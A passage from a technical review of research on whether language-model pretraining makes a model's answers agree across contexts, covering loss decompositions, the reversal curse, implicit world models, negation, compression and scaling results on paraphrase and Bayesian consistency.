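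To find out why, they split the loss into three parts:

L = H_train + R + Δ

- H_train is the entropy of the next token in the training text.
- R is the average KL divergence from the training frequencies to a reference prediction. The reference knows the facts of this world but treats all entities alike.
- Δ measures how much worse the model predicts the training text than the reference does. It is negative if the model does better.

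Only Δ depends on the model. A model that predicts exactly like the reference has Δ = 0, and one that reproduces the training frequencies has Δ = −R, the lowest possible. R is therefore the most a model can lower its loss below the reference's by learning the chance patterns of this text. It was 2.03 nats for each sentence that combined two facts. Most of this, 1.37 nats, came from the choice of the second relation. After "the mother of *a*'s", any of ten relations could follow, but on average the text contained only two combinations for each such opening, so a model can lower its loss by memorising which ones.

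Another 0.35 nats come from the second group. The training text never continued a phrase like "*a*'s mother" with a further relation for anyone in that group. Learning this saves ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each of that group's sentences. A model therefore lowers its loss by treating the openings of the test questions as impossible.

This looked like a good explanation of the decline, and Zhang and Chen tested it. Where several tokens could follow, they replaced the actual next token with a set of target probabilities.

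| Targets at the uncertain positions | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next token (ordinary training) | 78% | 49% |
| The training frequencies | 93% | 73% |
| The reference probabilities | 93% | 58% |
| None, with only the answer scored | 99% | 99% |

Using the training frequencies removes the randomness of which token each example shows, which helped. Using the reference probabilities also removes the reward for memorising, but this gave no further gain and the decline remained. The decline can therefore occur without either the randomness or the reward for memorising.

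One further experiment kept the reference probabilities as targets but scored only the answer in the sentences that combined two facts. The decline disappeared, and final accuracy was 99% to 100% in all six runs. A second experiment showed that during the decline the models still recalled every individual fact about the second group and nearly always identified the intermediate entity correctly. The error arose in the second step, looking up the mother's birthplace. How scoring the other tokens damages that step is unexplained.

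The experiment uses a small artificial language with one sentence pattern, and the contrast depends on design details. With rotary position encoding, a different way to represent token positions, a model trained on the answer alone also lost accuracy, from a peak of 99% to 82%. The experiment still shows that a model trained on next-token loss can leave a consistent solution after finding one. Doing so did not increase the loss, because no training sentence tested that solution.

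### Valid moves on an impossible map

A model can also fit nearly all the contexts it is given and still imply a world that could not exist. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan, given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. Each trained model's top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time.

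Their tests use the fact that each route has a definite state, consisting of the current intersection and the destination. Two routes should allow the same continuations if they reach the same state and different ones if they don't. *Compression* measures how consistently a model treats routes to the same state. *Distinction* measures how well it separates routes to different states, using two scores. Precision is the share of the model's differences in allowed continuations that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces. A perfect model scores 100% on all three measures.

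| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with varied travel times | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The map that researchers assembled from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

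The low scores of the first two models call for some caution, because the tests can penalize a model trained on shortest paths for correctly giving almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. The random-walk model is a clearer case because its training text covered many kinds of route. Half the time, it still failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. On the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games did well on these tests and one trained on championship games did badly, which again suggests that variety in the training text matters.

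Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the whole system exactly if, after every legal sequence, it allows all the legal next tokens and no others. This condition covers sequences that the training text never contains, and a model can predict next tokens almost perfectly without coming close to recovering the system. Their example is a simplified game of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns and may choose any column that is not full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the game and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

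The map errors led to invalid routes when the route left familiar contexts. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of this at each turn, the model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 66% of the time, down from 99%. With a 10% chance, it did so 6% of the time. The researchers found a similar mismatch in large chat models. GPT-4 solved all the three-person seating puzzles in a set, but its compression score on them was 21%.

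In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then finetuned it on a small amount of data to output the force on a planet. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed between slices of the data. The orbit text contains no forces, so the next-token loss on that text does not score them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion training tokens, and that the reason remains unclear.

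### Negation

Early language models handled negation badly. In *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (2022), Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Kassner and Schütze had masked models complete pairs such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". The predicted words overlapped heavily. BERT could learn both positive and negative facts that occurred in its training text but failed to generalise to facts that did not. Overlap alone is imperfect evidence of failure, since someone who writes "Birds cannot fly" may well be thinking of penguins. Kalouli and colleagues therefore also wrote sentences with plainly wrong answers, such as "mom" in "A mother is not a ...".

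These models date from 2018 to 2020, but recent work has found a different failure with negation in the training documents themselves. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports that a model finetuned on documents explicitly labeled as fictional still treats their main claims as true, an effect called Negation Neglect. Penman proposes a separate module that edits the training updates so that the labels affect what the model learns.

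The loss can fail to penalize a contradiction between contexts when the training text does not include one of them. Suppose an invented document reads "The following story is false. Marta Quell won the Lisbon marathon." Training scores the second sentence with the notice in the context. One model might give "the Lisbon marathon" a high probability after "Marta Quell won" only when such a notice precedes it, while another gives it the same probability with or without a notice. Both have the same loss on this document. The question "Did Marta Quell win the Lisbon marathon?", asked without the notice, is not in the training text, so the answer does not affect the loss. If the notice instead follows the story, the model has to predict the denial with the claim in the context, but training scores only the wording of the notice, and answering "yes" to the later question still does not increase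 the loss.

The kind of notice seems to matter. On the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan described informal finetuning tests in which a flat denial ("The document below is false") had little effect. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert call it false, significantly reduced how far the model treated it as true. The suggested reason is that these framings resemble text already in the model's training data. The tests are unreviewed, but the idea fits the reversal results, where models also generalised along familiar patterns.

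### Missing links and contradictions

A set of answers is contradictory only if they could not all be right in any possible world. By that standard, the model with two known facts contradicts itself most plainly. It names *b* as the mother of *a* and *c* as the birthplace of *b*, but gives a different place as the birthplace of *a*'s mother. Each question has exactly one right answer, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong.

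The reversal curse usually leaves a model unable to answer a question, which is not the same as contradicting itself. For example, a model may describe Daphne Barrington as the director of a film, yet give every name the same tiny probability when asked who directed that film. Its answers are compatible if it replies that it does not know, but it contradicts itself if it names another director. Dragonevskiy requires a claim to have the same credence however the question is worded, so even a model that says it does not know would fail. That requirement seems right for someone who wants to rely on the model's credences, but too strict as a definition of contradiction.

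Nearly all of the taxi model's individual routes are valid, and the contradiction appears only when someone combines thousands of them. In the negation case, if a model asserts a claim that a document labelled false, it is making a mistake about the world. It contradicts itself only if it also states in another context that the claim is false.

The reversal curse reflects a link that training did not store, since GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context. Zhang and Chen's models, by contrast, had stored both facts and could find the intermediate entity, but they lost the ability to use the second fact in combination with the first.

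## Whether shared weights and compression make answers agree

Despite failures like that of Zhang and Chen's models, there is a serious argument that pretraining favours agreement between answers, even though the loss does not require it.

1. A model has too few weights to store a separate answer for every context.
2. Storing a fact once, in a form that any context can use, takes less capacity than storing it once per context.
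3. Training finds the solutions that take less capacity.
4. So a model mostly relies on one stored copy of each fact, and its answers in separate contexts agree.

The compression argument doesn't require the loss to compare contexts, and it would apply even to questions that never occur in the training text. If it is right, a contradiction mostly shows that a model has not compressed its training text well enough.

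### What storing a fact once saves

Recording one birthday out of 365 possible dates takes 8.5 bits. For a million people, storing a separate copy for each of two wordings of the birthday question takes 17 million bits, while storing a single copy takes 8.5 million bits plus one rule that treats the two wordings alike. The rule is the same size however many people there are, so with enough facts, sharing one copy takes far fewer bits.

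The saving can vanish when sources disagree. In the earlier example of encyclopedias and forums that disagree about a claim A, giving one answer in both raises the loss by 0.195 nats per prediction. If the question occurs 482 times, storing both answers shortens the description of the text by about 94 nats, or 136 bits. If the second answer takes 8 bits to store, storing it reduces the total length once the question has occurred about 28 times. An ideal compressor would therefore merge the two answers for obscure questions and keep them separate for popular ones. It also needs a way to recognise the source, but it can store that once and use it for every question.

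There is some evidence that models can tell sources apart. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims attributed to invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments or newspapers to claims from individuals or social media, although repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this. The conflicting claims were all in one context, so the experiment does not show that pretraining stores a separate version of a claim for each source.

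Step 3 has a different problem. The usual theory of compression, the minimum description length principle, says to choose the model *M* that minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. The next-token loss, summed over the corpus, is only the second term. It does not charge for using more weights. Any preference for compact solutions must come from a shortage of capacity or from the training procedure, for example from weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

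A preference for compact solutions doesn't always favor shared ones. One copy of a fact that works in every context is more compact than two copies, but one that works only in the contexts the text contains may be more compact still. In Ma and colleagues' one-layer model, the smallest parameters that fit "Alice's husband is Bob" did not encode who Bob's wife was.

Step 1 is weaker for larger models, because they have room for more separate copies. Capacity is still scarce in real pretraining, where there is far more text than the weights can hold, but a frequently disputed question needs very little capacity.

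### Why varied wording matters

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that a model with plenty of capacity can store a fact in a form it can use in only one context. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They pretrained small models from scratch on the biographies, then finetuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

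The models' accuracy on questions depended on whether the biographies were varied. With one biography per person, the models recalled the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But they averaged only 9.7% on questions about the held-out people, mostly from birth dates, which always came right after the name.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about held-out people |
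|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

Even the largest model could not answer the questions after 1,350 passes over the single biographies. It had 682 million weights, or about 7,000 per person, and each person's facts amount to only about 50 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states. When a model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the person's employer only from the state at the token right before the employer appeared, not from the state just after the name. The model had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". That is enough to predict a biography in a fixed order, but it doesn't help with a question that gives only the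 name. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could identify all six facts from the name almost every time.

This result came mostly from the loss, not from a general pull towards compact storage. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes straight after the name, so a model that hasn't linked the two has a higher loss. With a single fixed order, linking them doesn't lower the loss.

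Two other results give the compression argument more support. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose for the others. When they included questions about half of the people in pretraining, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, who each had one biography. A model can learn a general way of storing facts from some cases and apply it to others.

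### Later tests

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates the effect of varied statements from the effect of practice with requests. Models learned some invented facts only as statements and were then tested on them in two request forms that never appeared in the training text, a list and a statement ending in a colon. The experiment varied how many *other* facts the training text presented in five different request forms.

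| Other facts written as requests | Correct in list form | Correct in colon form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 50.8% |
| 5% | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| 5%, but as reworded statements | 0.3% | 6.2% |

Rewording the statements barely helped. This may not conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because all their models practised answering questions during finetuning. Varied statements may link a fact to a name, while examples of requests teach the model to use that fact when someone asks. In both experiments, practice on some facts carried over to others.

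The evidence from larger-scale training is mixed. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that paraphrases help models with at least 7 billion parameters learn facts, but slightly harm a 1-billion-parameter model. Repeating the original text improved performance for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply, while paraphrased text kept improving performance for about 40. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) also finds repetition of limited use and treats paraphrasing as one of several ways to make facts generalise.

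*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an attempt to use this idea in production. Several ways of rewriting factual web pages improved benchmark scores in small experiments, but the gains were no longer statistically significant when the developers combined the methods or applied them at a larger scale. Longer pretraining runs with the rewritten pages also did not bring the expected improvement. One possible reason is that the web already states well-known facts in many ways. However, these benchmarks measure whether a model knows a fact, and a model could improve its score without answering more consistently.

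Different languages are a harder case, because the contexts share few words. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) presented invented facts in 200 to 300 short, varied documents per entity in each language, far more than the five versions that were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li. If the title's conclusion holds generally, a model can train on many varied statements of a fact in one language and still keep it separate from the same fact in another.

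### Correct and wrong solutions in the same corpus

The biographies never contradicted each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests what happens when the training text contains contradictions. It starts from the idea that a model which compresses its text should favour whichever of two conflicting accounts is easier to compress. One set of rules generates all the correct solutions to a type of mathematical problem, while random errors follow no rule, so a model has to memorise each one. A false rule that always makes the same mistake is about as easy to compress as the correct rule. Compression should therefore favour the truth over random errors but not over a consistent falsehood.

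The main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that matches the text gives each solution half the probability. The errors are random in one version, while in the other a single false rule produces all the errors for a type of problem, for example by always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

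The experiment tests whether training makes a model favor one account of a subject more strongly than that account's frequency in the training text would predict. The compression argument depends on this effect. The experiment does not directly compare answers across contexts, because both solutions follow the same statement of the problem.

Krestnikov's main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability, counted against every wrong solution the error generator could have written for that problem. For random errors, each problem had 12 such wrong solutions on average. A share of 50% means no preference.

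| Parameters | Share against random errors | Pairwise accuracy against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models preferred the correct solution to random errors. The smaller models' low shares don't necessarily mean that they preferred errors. Even when trained on error-free arithmetic, Krestnikov's 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%, because it spread probability over wrong answers it had never seen. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7%.

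Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure in earlier work, is the fraction of problems on which the correct solution is more probable than one particular wrong solution. It misleadingly suggests a strong preference for correct solutions at every model size. Suppose a model has learned that half of the solutions are wrong but can't remember which of 12 errors the text contained. It gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each error. Pairwise accuracy is then 100%, because the correct solution is more probable than any single error, yet the model has no preference for correctness. At 86 million parameters, the share is 9 points above chance and pairwise accuracy is 37 points above.

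The 59% share also raises the loss. The best prediction on these problems is 50%, so a share of 59% adds at least 0.016 nats each time a solution occurs. The preference comes from how the model learns, and a model that fitted this text perfectly would not have it.

### The consistent false rule

Against a single false rule, the share stayed slightly below 50% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to length, because the false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

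The same held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". After training on an equal mix of true and altered text, models assigned the true paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. The pairwise measure is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

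When a false rule is consistent, the model usually prefers whichever version is more common in its training text. A 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would behave this way.

One false rule was an exception. It changed only the first multiplication in a derivation and left the other steps correct. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution scored 55.6% against it. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which properties of a false rule determine the result.

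### Two failed tests of compression

Krestnikov also tried to show that compression causes the preference. If it does, the preference for the correct system should be stronger when the false system takes more bits to describe.

One experiment drew each error at random from several false rules instead of one. Wrong solutions then take more information to describe, because the model must also record which rule applied to each problem. Going from one rule to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the share of probability on correct answers barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and it fell to 38.7% with ten rules. More rules gave the model more wrong answers to spread its probability over, so each one became less likely relative to the correct answer. The rise in pairwise accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that compression favors correct answers.

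The other experiment used a single false rule that added an error from a fixed table, and tested longer tables. With one entry, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters, both against the error in the text and against all the errors the table could have produced. With 64 entries, its share was 71.8% against the error in the text but 51.3% against all possible errors. The models had not fully learned the longer table, and their uncertainty about which error to expect inflated the correct solution's share in the narrower comparison.

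Krestnikov withdraws an earlier version's claim that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description, and now offers compression only as an interpretation. The compression argument therefore lacks direct support from the experiment best suited to provide it.

### Errors that the model can predict

A further experiment kept the set of possible errors fixed, at about 17.5 per problem, and varied how errors were chosen from it. The choice was random in one corpus, while in another it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern that a model can learn. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on unseen problems.

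| How the corpus chose its errors | Share of the correct solution |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| By a calculation the models failed to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| No errors in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

The models preferred correct solutions only when they could not predict the error. When one digit of the problem revealed the error, they preferred the correct solution less than 50% of the time. The digit works like a clue to the source, and a model that learns which mistake goes with which digit gives different kinds of wrong answers in different contexts.

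The result does not show that the models preferred the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution received 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selected. Combining the two measurements gives roughly 43% for the correct solution, 24% for the selected error and a third for other errors. The model's arithmetic predictions may have been less certain, and Krestnikov's saved data cannot distinguish this from a shift towards the false system. The two corpora also contained different problems, and the models with more than a billion parameters had at most two training runs per condition.

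Model size made little difference within this range. With random errors, models preferred correct solutions 56.8% of the time at 418 million parameters and 56.6% at 3.08 billion. Longer training might change this, since the samples used in training totaled less than half the length of the training text.

### A shared signal for reliability

A model can also use the same internal representation of a fact across contexts and still give different answers. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) assume that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat.

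They build this into a simple corpus. Each text lists a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can check whether the first is correct to help predict the second. After "Paris", "British" is almost certain, but after "Rome" any nationality could follow.

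Compared with ignoring this clue, using it lowers the loss on the final attribute by the entropy of ρ when there are very many possible attributes:

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.693 nats if half of the texts are true and 0.056 nats if 99% are. It applies to every subject, so one general signal that a text is reliable can be worth learning even when each fact is rare.

Small transformers learned to represent whether a text was true. In the main experiment, with 512 subjects and 99% true texts, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches and at first predicted the correct attribute even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, a linear classifier could suddenly detect from the model's internal states whether a text was true. At about the same time, the model began to assign less probability to the correct attribute in false texts. The signal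 also appeared when 99.9% of the texts were true, but not when all of them were.

The signal depends on shared storage, because the model can recognise "Rome" as wrong only by comparing it with a stored "Paris". The model therefore uses the same stored facts for reliable and unreliable texts, but it answers differently in the two because a correct continuation is a worse prediction in an unreliable text.

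Larger pretrained models behave similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues had Llama-3-8B complete factual sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal states in the direction that separates true from false sentences tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false sentences. This suggests the fact was still available but the context had suppressed it.

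They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its pretraining. The share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 82% at step 80,000, but only to 88% by the end. The model's extra uncertainty after false statements kept growing over the same period, from 0.22 to 0.42 to 0.52. The order resembles that of the small models, though the change was more gradual and the two processes overlapped.

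The starting assumption has less support. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Two events from the same article were both labelled as certain not to have happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article can correctly report that an attack did not take place, so this is a weak measure of how falsehoods cluster.

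"Truth" here also means only the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in the simple corpus, where false attributes are random. If most texts repeated the same mistake, the model would store it as the standard and treat accurate texts as unreliable. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods are not random, and they present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

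### What sharing can deliver

The compression argument is right that models share storage between contexts, and that a habit of sharing learned on some facts can spread to others. It is wrong that agreement generally takes the least storage, because that depends on what the text says and how it says it.

A model's answers are most likely to agree on a fact, such as a well-documented birthday, when writers state it in many forms and their mistakes follow no pattern. Even then, correct statements had only a modest advantage over scattered errors in Krestnikov's experiments, and answers in another language may not benefit.

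A model can store a falsehood as compactly as a truth. If nearly all writers repeat the same misconception in many wordings, the model can store it once and repeat it in every context.

Neither shared weights nor compression makes answers agree when the training text states a fact in only one form, as in the reversal curse, or when the context reveals which version comes next. If encyclopedias and forums disagree about a subject, a model that got better at telling the two sources apart would contradict itself more between contexts, even if it stored everything else about the subject only once.

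## Whether larger base models contradict themselves less

Larger models trained on more text usually have a lower next-token loss. A lower loss limits how far a model's answers can differ between contexts that share a target. This limit is easy to calculate. It is useful for very common contexts but too loose to rule anything out for nearly all others. We need experiments to answer the question for those contexts, and the two most direct ones on base models seem to have opposite results.

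### What a lower loss guarantees

Suppose writers say "yes" with the same frequency p in two contexts, each of weight w. A model with total excess loss e gives "yes" the probabilities q₁ and q₂ in these contexts, and K₁ and K₂ are the corresponding KL terms. The two contexts contribute w(K₁ + K₂) to the excess loss, and every other context contributes at least zero, so K₁ + K₂ is at most e/w.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that two distributions with a small KL divergence between them cannot differ much. Here it gives |q₁ − p| ≤ √(K₁/2), and the same for q₂. The gap between the two answers is therefore at most √(K₁/2) + √(K₂/2). For a fixed sum of K₁ and K₂, this is largest when each equals e/(2w), which gives

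|q₁ − q₂| ≤ √(e/w)

The formula for the extra loss from disagreement gives a slightly tighter limit, √(1 − exp(−e/w)), which a model can reach when p is 0.5. The table shows both limits for an excess loss of 0.01 nats.

| Weight of each context | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.198 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.470 |
| 0.01 | 1 (no limit) | 0.795 |
| 0.001 | no limit | 0.99998 |

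A weight of 0.04 means that one context makes up 4% of the model's predictions, far more than any single question does. If two questions each appear a thousand times in a corpus the size of Yang's, the excess loss would have to fall below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per prediction to guarantee that their answers lie within 0.1 of each other.

A real model's excess loss is unknown because the entropy of human text is unknown, but comparing two models gives a lower bound for the one with the higher loss. If a larger model's loss on the same text is 0.05 nats lower, the smaller model's excess loss is at least 0.05 nats.

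The guarantee is better for a whole class of contexts than for a single pair. Suppose pair *i* in the class has weight w_i in each of its two contexts and a gap of d_i. Each pair adds at least w_i·d_i² to the excess loss e, so the weighted average of the squared gaps is at most e divided by the sum of the w_i. If the excess loss is 0.0001 and the w_i add up to 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) gap is at most 0.1, even if the class contains a million different questions.

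This is only an average, though. With the same figures, the model could assign credences of 0.95 and 0.05 to the same claim in about one pair in 170, by weight, if it made no other errors. Making a model larger can therefore make its answers consistent on a common kind of question without ruling out a contradiction in any particular rare pair.

### Where a lower loss widens the gap

If the two contexts have different targets p₁ and p₂, the same steps show that q₁ − q₂ differs from p₁ − p₂ by at most √(e/w). This bound shrinks as the loss falls, so the gap between the model's predictions must stay closer to the gap in the text.

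As with the encyclopedias and forums, the best prediction can then contradict itself, and Dragonevskiy derives the size of the contradiction in a simple case. Two authors write equally often, one always asserting a claim and the other always denying it. Each prefers a different one of two styles and uses it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ measures how well style identifies the author. The best predictor gives the claim a credence of (1 + ρ)/2 in the asserting author's preferred style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the other, so a bettor can make a guaranteed profit of ρ.

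With ρ = 0.6, the credences are 0.8 and 0.2. A small model that cannot recognise the styles gives 0.5 in both, which is consistent but has an excess loss of 0.193 nats per answer. A larger model that learns the styles removes this excess loss, but its credences then differ by 0.6. More data and parameters cannot close that gap, because the predictions that minimise the loss also differ by 0.6.

Dragonevskiy grants that a predictor is right to use style as a clue to the author, and attributes the problem to how people use the model. A user who happens to ask in slang has given no evidence about the claim, but the model's answer shifts as if the slang were informative. The theorem assumes authors who never waver and who disagree only about the one claim, so the size of ρ in real text is an open question.

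### Agreement between paraphrases

Paraphrase tests have the longest record of measurements by model size. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark that states the same fact in several wordings and checks whether a model fills in the same answer each time. An inconsistent model might complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with "Edinburgh" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with "London".

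Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, cleaned up the benchmark and ran it on base models, including four sizes of LLaMA. They kept 30 relations and 21,830 facts, and had the models choose among the answers that occur in the data for each relation. They measured consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer.

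| Base model | Consistency | Correct with the original wording | Correct with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58% | 46% | 27% |
| BERT-large | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| LLaMA 30B | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% |

Larger models are more consistent, and Hagström and colleagues note that Elazar and colleagues had found the same in 2021. LLaMA gained only about one percentage point of consistency per doubling in size, with diminishing returns. At that rate, reaching 90% through size alone would take more than a dozen further doublings. The largest model answered three quarters of the facts correctly in the original wording, but it was correct in every wording for fewer than half of them.

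Some of the measured inconsistency is not contradiction. The allowed answers for a birthplace include both Glasgow and Scotland, which can both be true of the same person, and some templates produce odd English such as "died at Edinburgh". All the models did worse on the affected items.

Hagström and colleagues also tested Atlas, a model with only 330 million parameters that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers. It reached 74% consistency, compared with 60% without the lookup, although it had not been trained to answer without passages. The lookup improved consistency more than making LLaMA nine times larger did. Two wordings of a question tend to retrieve similar passages, so much of the text that decides the answer is the same in both contexts.

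Much larger models are still sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares accuracy on English and Spanish versions of the same science questions, scoring each multiple-choice option by the probability of its text. Accuracy was higher in English by 4.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 4.0 points for Nemotron-3-120B. When the scoring allowed several paraphrases of each option, the gaps shrank to 1.9 and 2.7 points. So a good part of the apparent lack of knowledge in Spanish was a preference for particular wordings, as in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

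Which model is more consistent across paraphrases can depend on the measure. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), most of the pretrained-only models had a KL divergence under 0.15 between their answers to paraphrased questions. The larger qwen-7b-base had more than 0.5, which makes it less consistent by that measure. But its probabilities for the options correlated at above 0.7 across paraphrases, while those of every other model correlated at below 0.2. A likely explanation is that the small models gave all the options similar probabilities, so their answers barely changed between wordings.

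### Bayesian updating improves with size

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, looked for a more demanding kind of agreement in base models. Bayes' theorem fixes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. If evidence *x* is three times as probable under hypothesis c₁ as under c₂, then learning *x* should triple the odds of c₁ against c₂. In logarithms,

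log [P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. Each probability comes from a separate run of the model, so the test compares separate contexts. The prior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is". The likelihood is the probability of "social observers" after a text that gives Austen as the favourite and continues "I prefer reading". The posterior is the probability of "Jane Austen" after a text that first mentions the taste for social observers.

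GPT-4o generated the material in ten categories, each with at least five hypotheses, twenty pieces of evidence and three opening remarks. This produced 6,460 comparisons per model. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across these comparisons, and a score of 1 means the two are perfectly proportional.

| Base models | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope of observed against expected updates | Updates in the right direction |
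|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The model families also differ in age and training text, so comparisons within a family are better evidence. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison because its developers trained every size on the same text. The coefficient rose by about 0.03 with each doubling of the parameter count in all five families.

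The trend over training steps was positive but not statistically significant. This is a little surprising, since more steps also lower the loss, but the comparison included only four Pythia models. The coefficient also rose with scores on six capability benchmarks, and the trend was statistically significant for four of them.

Even the best models are far from Bayesian. A coefficient of 0.743 means that expected updates account for about 55% of the variance in observed ones, and one update in four went in the wrong direction. Every model also updated too little. Suppose the odds of Austen against Shakespeare start at 1 to 2 and the evidence should triple them, raising Austen's share from 33% to 60%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, with a slope of 0.457, would multiply the odds by only 1.65, raising Austen's share to 45%. Imran and colleagues found that the shortfall was related to how improbable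 the evidence texts were, but left the cause open.

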